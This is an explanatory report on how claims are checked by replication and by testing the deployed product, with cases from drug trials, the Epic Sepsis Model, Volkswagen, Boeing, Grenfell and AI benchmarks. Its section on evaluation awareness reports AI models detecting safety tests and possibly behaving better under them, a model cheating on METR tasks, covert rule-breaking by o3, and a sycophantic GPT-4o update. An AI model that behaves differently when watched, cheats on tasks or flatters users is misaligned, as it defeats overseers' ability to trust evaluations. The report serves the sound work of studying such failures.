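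AI may make re-analysis even less work. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models re-analysed published studies and reached the original conclusion in 80 to 83 percent of cases, but closely matched the original effect size in only 24 to 34 percent. The models probably weren't repeating memorized answers. When the researchers asked one model about 180 papers, it claimed to recall 14 and didn't get the effect size roughly right for any of them. When the effect sizes differ, either the model or the original team could be wrong, so for now this method is better for choosing which studies a person should check than for settling which analysis was right.

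Besides exposing a lucky sample, a replication can show that the first result depended on something the first team didn't report. Suppose the vendor's engineers corrected mislabelled laboratory results by hand before running the program, and didn't think this worth reporting. A second team that follows the written method won't make those corrections, and the program will do worse. A re-analysis wouldn't reveal this, because the vendor's records already contain the corrected results.

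If the program fails an external validation at a rural hospital, that hospital shouldn't buy it, even if the vendor's figure is right for the hospitals where it was measured.

### What a second positive result is worth

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 10 percent are true. Each test has 80 percent power, meaning a true claim has an 80 percent chance of a positive result. A false claim has a 5 percent chance of one.

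| | True claims | False claims | Chance that a claim in this row is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one positive result | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| After two positive results | 64 | about 2 | 97% |

For a claim that has passed k independent tests, the general formula is

P(true) = π × powerᵏ / (π × powerᵏ + (1 − π) × αᵏ)

where π is the share of claims that were true to begin with and α is the false-positive rate.

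A claim that passes the first test and fails the second has about a 27 percent chance of being true. That is much lower than the 64 percent chance after the first test but still higher than the original 10 percent, so after one failed replication it is better to run a third test than to declare the claim false.

The answer depends heavily on π. If half of the claims had been true, a claim with one positive result would have been 94 percent likely to be true, and a second test would have added little. Replication is therefore most valuable for surprising claims, which are less likely to be true at the outset.

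The calculation also assumes that the two tests don't share a flaw. Suppose 10 percent of the false claims would pass any test of a particular design, perhaps because the design lets the program see the doctor's diagnosis. Of the 900 false claims, 90 pass every time, and about 40 of the rest pass the first test by luck. A claim with one positive result is then only 38 percent likely to be true, and a second positive result from the same design raises this to only 41 percent. A third would lower it to 36 percent, because true claims sometimes fail a test and those 90 false claims never do. But a positive result from a second test without the flaw would raise the chance from 38 percent to 91 percent.

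A committee that hears about two successful trials should ask what they had in common. If the vendor chose the patients, cleaned the records and trained the staff for both, the second trial may add very little evidence.

### Two trials or one

The 1962 drug law required "investigations", in the plural, and the FDA usually took this to mean at least two successful trials. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in one trial (the other 2.5 percent is the chance of appearing to do harm). Its chance of appearing to work in both of two trials is about 1 in 1,600.

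The rule was weaker than this suggests, because it didn't limit how many trials could fail. A company that ran ten trials of a useless drug would have about a 1 in 40 chance of at least two successes. The FDA's reviewers see the failed trials and can take them into account, but about half of the trials in the agency's files on 12 approved antidepressants had failed.

Congress loosened the rule in 1997 by letting FDA accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug works. Zhang and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open in 2020 that the share of newly approved drugs supported by at least two main trials fell from 81 percent in the mid-1990s to 53 percent in 2015–2017. In February 2026, FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his colleague Vinay Prasad announced in the New England Journal of Medicine that one trial would become the default. They argued that a single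 well-run trial, combined with what scientists now know about a drug's biology, can be convincing enough, and that a second one takes more money and time.

There are good arguments for the change. If a drug clearly saved lives in its first trial, a second would mean giving some patients a placebo instead of a treatment that probably works. One large trial can also rule out chance as well as two smaller ones if the regulator requires a p-value of about 0.001 rather than 0.05. And when the same company runs both trials to the same plan, the second has many of the same flaws.

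A single trial, however large, can't reveal a flaw that affects all of it, such as a coding error or an outcome that patients could influence by guessing which drug they had been given. In 2017 the FDA published 22 case studies of products whose promising mid-stage results did not hold up in larger trials. The agency chose these examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

A second trial matters more when fewer of the drugs that get this far work. If half of them work, one successful trial with 80 percent power leaves a 3 percent chance that the drug is useless. If one in ten works, the chance is 22 percent, and a second successful trial would bring it down to about 1 percent. Requiring one trial by default is therefore reasonable for a drug whose mechanism is well understood, but risky for a drug that nobody expected to work.

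### How often laboratory findings hold up

Drug companies have a strong reason to repeat other people's experiments, since they may spend years developing a drug based on one. In 2011, researchers at Bayer reported that they could confirm only about a quarter of 67 published findings. The next year, Glenn Begley, who had led cancer research at Amgen, and Lee Ellis wrote in Nature that Amgen's scientists had confirmed 6 of 53 "landmark" cancer studies.

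Chance alone can't explain a result that bad. If all 53 findings had been true and each repetition had 80 percent power, about 42 should have succeeded. Begley and Ellis wrote that when a repetition failed, the team tried to contact the original scientists, borrowed their materials and sometimes repeated the work in their laboratory. But they didn't name the 53 studies, so nobody outside Amgen could check whether the failed repetitions had been done fairly.

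The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was much more open. It set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and published its peer-reviewed plans before starting. In 2021 Tim Errington and colleagues reported in eLife that they had repeated only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. None of the 193 had been described fully enough for another laboratory to repeat it without asking the original researchers, who didn't reply or didn't help for about a third of the experiments.

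Many papers report several effects from one experiment. For positive effects with numerical results, 39 of 97 replications (40 percent) met at least three of the project's five criteria for success. The median effect was 85 percent smaller than in the original papers. Findings of no effect were replicated more often, in 12 of 15 cases.

Some of the original scientists blamed the replications. Cells that two laboratories buy under the same name can behave differently, and a technician new to a delicate method may do it badly. The project's records give this objection some support, since about two-thirds of the plans needed changes once the experiments began, and the teams could make fewer than half of those changes. Errington and colleagues accept that a failed replication doesn't disprove a finding. But clumsy work should sometimes produce larger effects, and 92 percent of the effects were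 smaller than the originals. This looks more like the result of journals publishing the most striking experiments, as in the example of the vendor's best version out of twenty.

A company that wants to make a drug has little use for an effect that only one laboratory can produce, even if the effect is real.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have already bought a product much like the one in this report's running example. Epic Systems makes software for electronic patient records, and in 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The hospital picks the score that triggers an alert. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to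 predict depends on hospital factors* states that more than half of US hospitals did, but that figure is probably for Epic's record software.

Epic reported an accuracy of 76 to 83 percent. This figure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC isn't the share of sepsis cases caught, and it doesn't depend on the score at which the hospital sets its alert.

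Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The researchers defined sepsis by criteria from federal health agencies and counted only scores from before its onset. The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

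| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model caught 33 percent of cases, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or about seven false alarms for each true one. The committee in the earlier example wanted at least 70 percent of cases caught and at most five false alarms for each true one, so this model would have failed both requirements.

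Doctors had already begun treating many of the 843 patients. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped.

Epic replied that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The last point is fair, and some hospitals reported success with the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*. The complaint about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would have missed even more. Changing the threshold also would not have changed the AUROC.

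The better explanation for the gap is that Epic and the researchers measured different things. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when doctors intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. He said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but had used a definition that isn't useful to hospitals. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had already acted.

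A later study of 77,582 stays at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested how much this matters. It scored the same model on the same patients three times, changing only which predictions it counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Cases caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
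| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A vendor could have used the first row to claim that the model "detects eight in ten cases". In the last row, which is closest to what a hospital wants, the model did slightly worse than chance. Early predictions are also based on less data, which might account for part of the drop.

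Singh also worked on this study, and both studies used Michigan's patients, so this one isn't fully independent of the first. Other teams have had mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the original model. According to Malcom, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses. A hospital couldn't safely rely on Epic's figure or Michigan's.

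Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, addresses some of the earlier criticisms, and lets each hospital adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They had learned Epic's own figures, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, in a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees.

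This time the developer's claim held up. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers set the alert to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share with the old version. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis.

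However, the same alert setting would not have worked everywhere. Catching 60 percent of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The new version is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that quoted the AUROC to its staff would need to mention the exclusion, because those patients would get no useful warning.

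Wong and colleagues couldn't rule out that the alerts had improved the model's apparent accuracy. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. The study wasn't designed to show whether the model saves lives. Every site had also adjusted the model beforehand, so the results don't apply to a hospital that installs it without adjusting it.

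By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the first Michigan study.

### Repeating tests of AI models

In principle, a benchmark is much easier to repeat than a hospital study. In an early example, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. No other model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April and found that it solved about 10 percent.

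OpenAI's figure was real. The company had given the model far more computing power, and its announcement also included a lower score close to Epoch's. Epoch had also used a newer set of problems and its own harness, and ARC Prize said that the released o3 was not the same model as the one it had tested in December. Epoch's test therefore couldn't show how much of the gap came from each cause, but it gave customers a rough idea of what to expect from the model they could buy.

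Epoch wasn't entirely independent either, since OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. Anyone who reruns a benchmark also reuses its faulty questions.

Some developers' claims come with no test to repeat. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 73 claims that a new technique improved a model, taken from technical reports on 40 openly downloadable language models. A developer can check such a claim by training the model with and without the technique while keeping everything else the same. Only 19 claims came with such a comparison. Another 20 came with a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 came with none. Two language models classified the claims and a third settled their disagreements, so the exact counts are open to question.

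Even a well-documented test may be impossible to repeat because the developer has withdrawn the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that 10 of its own 15 models were no longer available in August 2026. Withdrawn models were also an obstacle in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), a review of software engineering research, and eight of the studies it covers didn't name the model they used. Developers can't withdraw openly downloadable models in the same way, because other people keep copies.

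Academic publishing makes the problem worse. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) describes a paper that was published three days after it was accepted, when the newest model in it was already about 287 days old. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson told Axios that AI findings can have "a very short shelf life" (*AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, 2026).

In November 2026 Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford published an estimate of how long findings about language models' behaviour continue to hold in newer models. They took 50 widely cited findings that other researchers had published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared in newer models,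 on average about 16 months after researchers described them. Overcomplicating simple mathematics problems lasted about six weeks, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient far more often than other people lasted more than three years.

Newer models approve of users' preferences more often, more strongly favour their own writing over that of people and other models, and are worse at producing random numbers. A buyer can't assume that a flaw found two years ago has gone or that it remains.

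The original findings may have been correct even though they disappeared in later tests, because the models had changed. The newer models may also still have the behaviour, because Queen and Zou reused published prompts, which developers could have seen and trained their models to handle. New prompts that probe for the same behaviour would be a stronger test. Their analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. People also still use older models. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, pointed out that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, even though the newest models rarely produce them.

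### An enzyme and 722 manuscripts

AI companies have also begun to announce scientific discoveries by their models. In September 2026 Anthropic said its Claude model had discovered a "novel enzyme system" in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic's scientists then analysed and tested the finding.

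The announcement made several claims, and each needs a different check. The first is that the pattern exists, which another team can confirm by looking at the sequences. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. If he is right, his work is stronger evidence that the pattern is real than any of the praise Anthropic quoted.

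The second claim is about what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected the system was a new way of editing genes, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. But Anthropic's researchers have not worked out the system's function, and their research has not been peer-reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results "don't demonstrate gene editing", though he thought they deserved further investigation. Only laboratory experiments can settle what the system does, preferably in more than one laboratory.

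The third claim, that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", matters most to someone deciding whether to buy Claude for research. Mestre's work is evidence against it. He had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account, and says that information about his work may have reached the model. He can't show that this happened, and thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic did not reply to a request for comment. Outsiders could test the claim by giving the same prompt and database to a model that had certainly never been exposed to Mestre's work, and repeating the search several times. They would also need the full record of what Anthropic's scientists told the agents.

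Mathematical claims are easier to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, according to The Next Web. In September, OpenAI had claimed to have solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow with the same model. Mathematicians then complained, as Mestre did, that the company had given too little credit to earlier work.

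Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that the reader can supply, and an error in one of them can go unnoticed for years. A Lean proof has to include every step, and a small program checks that each follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Anyone can run this check on their own computer without trusting OpenAI or its model. The outcome doesn't depend on chance, so repeating the check after a proof has passed adds almost nothing.

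A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem the manuscript claims to prove. A formula in Lean can mean something slightly different from what a mathematician would expect. In Lean's standard library, for instance, dividing a number by zero gives zero. They should also check that the proof doesn't assume an extra axiom. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether the result is new or important. Mathematicians have to check the manuscripts without a Lean proof in the usual way, and OpenAI warns that these could contain errors.

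A buyer also can't tell from a correct proof how good the model is at mathematics. They would need to know how many problems it had attempted, how much help people gave it, and what each attempt cost. An independent team could find out by testing the model on a fresh set of problems, but only if OpenAI gave them access.

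## Checking that the product tested is the product deployed

In a study published in 2014, two Volkswagen diesels easily passed the official emissions test at a California government laboratory. Repeating the test would not have revealed that the cars polluted more on the road, because their software detected the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while it was running. A test can mislead a buyer just as badly if the developer changes the product afterwards, or if the item tested was different from the one on sale.

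### Cars that recognised the test

Regulators test a car on rollers, following a fixed sequence of speeds so that they can compare models. Manufacturers therefore know exactly what the test will involve. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, a car speeds up and slows down while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls in full, and otherwise it cut them back. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, cars with this "defeat device" emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard in normal driving. Yacobucci (2015) reports in a briefing for Congress that the company admitted putting the software in nearly half a million cars.

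The engineers who exposed this were studying how European diesels sold in the United States performed on real roads, and did not set out to catch anyone. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the study from West Virginia University for about $69,000. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads. They identified the cars only by letter, but CAFEE (2019), the university centre that did the work, later named them.

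| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the standard | About half the standard |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the standard | A little over a third of the standard |
| BMW X5 | Within the standard, except about 10 times on hills | Not tested |

Per kilometre, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as it did on the rollers.

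Innocent explanations didn't fit well. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions relative to the laboratory test, since that test includes a cold start and emissions controls work poorly when cold. The Jetta emitted 19 to 90 percent more while it was burning soot out of its filter, but that is still less than double. The BMW served as a rough control, because it drove the same types of route and mostly met the standard. Its result on hills shows that a car can exceed the standard on the road without cheating, since the limit applied to a gentler laboratory cycle. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody, and warned against generalising from three cars.

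Volkswagen took another sixteen months to confess. It blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen confessed only after the regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

In a letter reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015), EPA then told all manufacturers that it was adding tests designed to find defeat devices. An official said the companies did not need to know what these tests would be. Engineers can't easily write software to recognise a test if they don't know what it involves. Measuring emissions on the road is better still, because a car can pass everywhere people drive only if its emission controls stay on.

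### Models that recognise an evaluation

AI models can also detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An obviously invented company name or an unguarded password, apparently left as a temptation, might give a test away. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that detected the test, but a model may learn to do this without anyone intending it, because its training data includes descriptions of AI tests and its training rewards it for passing similar ones.

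In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. The same year, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested, without being asked, in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated safety test.

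Early in 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, began examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model's output contained so many remarks about being tested that Apollo gave no formal assessment, because it thought it would learn little without much more work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a written statement by OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

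The effect on a safety claim depends on how many of the tests the model recognises. Suppose that a model shows no misbehaviour in 1,000 attempts, and that it always behaves well when it recognises a test, whatever it would do otherwise. Only the attempts it didn't recognise are then informative, and the rule of three gives the highest misbehaviour rate that the results leave plausible:

| Share of tests recognised | Informative attempts | Upper bound on the real rate |
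|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 13% | 870 | 0.34% |
| 80% | 200 | 1.5% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

Volkswagen's laboratory results belong in the last row of the table, because software in its cars detected the emissions test and lowered emissions while it ran. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped. Nobody knows which row applies to an AI model, because a model can detect that it is being tested without writing this in its output.

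A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more than any other public model, so being tested didn't make it behave well. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of recognising a test by suppressing the patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that represent being in one. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests, which suggests that awareness had improved its results, though not hugely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

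A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained the o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from o3 getting better at spotting tests.

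A model can be tested on real work, much as a car can be tested on the road. With customers' permission, a developer can take past conversations, remove the customers' names, and have the new model write the next reply. This avoids invented scenarios, although an agent that needs tools will have to be given simulated ones, which it may detect are fake. A simpler option for a buyer is to open an ordinary account, without telling the developer which one, and mix test cases with routine work.

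Once a few customers have the model, the developer can compare how often it misbehaves in their work with how often it misbehaved in tests. A large gap would be like the difference between the Volkswagen Jetta's emissions on the road and on the test rollers. This comparison works for common failures, such as deleted files or false reports of finished work, but not for harms too serious to wait for a first case.

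### An aircraft that changed after its assessment

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Pilots would normally encounter it only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

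In March 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing changed MCAS to work at lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The Seattle Times reported that the change also removed a safeguard. MCAS had previously activated only when both the G-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high. After the change, a high angle reading was enough to activate it, and MCAS took that reading from only one sensor at a time.

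An international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or a preliminary safety assessment, to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has long authorised Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to them. The FAA had at first kept the approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, one of the documents that covered MCAS, but it delegated that too the next month. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

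On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the MCAS redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight indicated that the nose was much too high, and MCAS pushed it down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The plane crashed, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

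Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new MCAS working during test flights. Even the one party's staff who wrote the committee's report accept that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information, but they object that it reached different people in fragments. The panel of regulators and the Transportation Department's inspector general also found this. After the first crash, an unfinished FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. This suggests the rules were inadequate, since Boeing could apparently comply with them while an important safety document was out of date.

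A new assessment might not have prevented the crashes. In December 2015, before the redesign, a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a colleague incorrectly answered a similar question by saying that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty. A formal reassessment would at least have required someone to check that answer for the much more powerful redesigned system.

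The missing check was a requirement to re-test after changes. A safety assessment should list the facts it depends on, such as the maximum movement, the range of speeds and the number of sensors, and it should lapse when any of them changes. It should also identify the version assessed, because different systems can share a name. Boeing had already put a system called MCAS on a military tanker, but that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick, so its safety record was not evidence about the 737 MAX.

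### Changes after the system card

AI developers change their products far more often than Boeing does. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it began to flatter users and praise their bad ideas. The results of the company's standard tests had looked good, and users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release covered flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The product was called GPT-4o throughout, and its system card dated from the previous August.

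A developer can cause similar problems without changing the model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions, which had been live for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault. A customer who checked only the model's version number would have missed the change. The identifier on a test result therefore has to cover the instructions, tools, safeguards and settings as well as the model.

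Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit conditions, and that they expire automatically when the conditions no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of the live service. Repeating every test after every small edit would be impractical, so the tests should depend on the change:

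| Change since the assessment | Claim it may undermine | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model under the same product name | Every measured rate | Everything |
| New instructions | What the product refuses, and how it treats users | Refusals and a sample of ordinary tasks |
| New tool, such as web access or running code | "The model can't do this" | Dangerous abilities, with the tool switched on |
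| Weaker filter or less monitoring | "Safeguards would stop an attacker" | Attempts by skilled people to get past them |
| New kind of user or data | Effectiveness | Performance in that setting |

Small changes also add up. If a developer accepts any update that lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, ten updates could lower it by nearly ten points without triggering a review. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last one that had a full assessment, not just with the version before it.

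A buyer can ask for a fixed version, advance notice of changes and time to test them, although developers eventually withdraw old versions. It can also keep its own set of test cases and run them every week. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 200 cases per run give a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 percent to 80 percent, while detecting a fall to 85 percent takes about 700. When the vendor sends release 3.3 of its sepsis program, the hospital can do even better by continuing to use release 3.2 and running the new one silently on the same patients until it knows how the alerts differ.

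### Fire tests on something else

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread mainly through cladding panels with a plastic core. The foam insulation behind the panels also contributed, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). Most of that insulation was RS5000, made by Celotex.

In May 2014, Celotex had its RS5000 insulation tested at the Building Research Establishment as part of a full-size mock wall. Walls pass or fail this test based on the temperatures recorded above the fire. The wall passed, and Celotex advertised RS5000 as suitable for tall buildings. Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation tested with extra fire resisting materials, expert report says* describes how the wall also contained 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, a fire-resisting material, between the temperature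 recorders. The test report did not mention these boards. Celotex withdrew the test in January 2018, and the inquiry later concluded that the company had dishonestly misled its customers.

Celotex says the managers in place when it carried out its own review, after the fire, had not known about the differences. A spokesperson quoted in Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released* added that independent tests have since shown that the wall described in the marketing met the safety criteria. If so, Celotex's claim about that wall was true, but the 2014 test was still not evidence for it. A pass for that wall would not have covered Grenfell either, because the marketing described a wall faced with fibre cement, while Grenfell's panels had a core of polyethylene, which burns.

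Arconic, which made those panels, had used certificates for one product to sell another. In July 2006 its UK sales representative warned senior colleagues that the fire certificate for its older panel, Reynobond 160 PE, did not apply to the Reynobond 55 PE it was now selling. He admitted the company had been sending customers certificates for the wrong products to see whether that would satisfy them.

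The same cladding panel can burn differently depending on how a builder fixes it to the wall. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE panel both as flat, riveted sheets and folded into hanging trays called cassettes. The riveted version did reasonably well, but the cassettes burned so fiercely that the laboratory stopped the test early. Arconic nevertheless obtained a British certificate that gave no warning about the cassettes, and sent it to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower. The contractor installed cassettes. Arconic denies that it misled anyone.

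Existing methods could have caught all of this. An independent observer could have photographed each layer of Celotex's wall as the builders put it up, or taken the wall apart afterwards and compared it with the report. A laboratory can also buy its samples from an ordinary distributor, so that the manufacturer cannot prepare them for the test. The Grenfell contractor needed only to ask whether the certificate covered the exact panel and form it planned to install.

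### Coding tests with leaked answers and faulty marking

An AI benchmark is supposed to contain problems the model hasn't seen, because customers will give it new ones. If the problems were in its training data, the benchmark measures performance that customers won't get, much like the test of Celotex's wall with the extra boards. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of new problems and has memorized the answers to 30 percent of the benchmark. It will score about 72 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6). This can happen without cheating, because developers train on much of the public internet, which often includes the answers.

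SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. The model has to fix each bug, and automatic tests that it can't see determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024 after paying programmers to screen out bad problems, and for over a year it was the most widely quoted measure of coding ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped using it. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 are about one in six of the whole benchmark, so a programmer who fixed every bug correctly might have scored only 84 percent. The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the problems most likely to be faulty.

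OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and their answers in training. The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test requires a function to have a particular name, which the bug report never mentions. A programmer who hasn't seen the original fix will probably choose another name and fail, whereas a model that remembers the fix will use the right name and pass. Above a certain score, a higher result may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

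Faulty marking is easy to find if someone looks for it. A programmer who hasn't seen the official answers can solve a sample of the problems, and an expert can investigate whenever a working solution fails the test. Screening once isn't enough, as OpenAI learned from its own benchmark. It recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited that and found faults there too.

The remedy for leaked answers is a private test set. Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, took some of its problems from companies' private code and kept them secret. When the benchmark launched in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23 percent of the public problems but only 15 percent of the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 23 percent to 18. The private code may have been harder, so the difference doesn't measure how much the models remembered. The private score is still the better guide for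 a company whose own code is private.

When a test is private, outsiders can't check it for the kind of errors that OpenAI found, but the owner can let a second organisation inspect the questions in confidence. The owner should also replace the questions regularly, because testing a model means sending it the questions, and the developer may keep a copy.

Testing on new material avoids much of this trouble. A software company can test a model on bugs its programmers fixed last month. The hospital can test the sepsis program on patients it admitted after the vendor finished release 3.2, since the vendor can't have trained the program on records that didn't exist yet.

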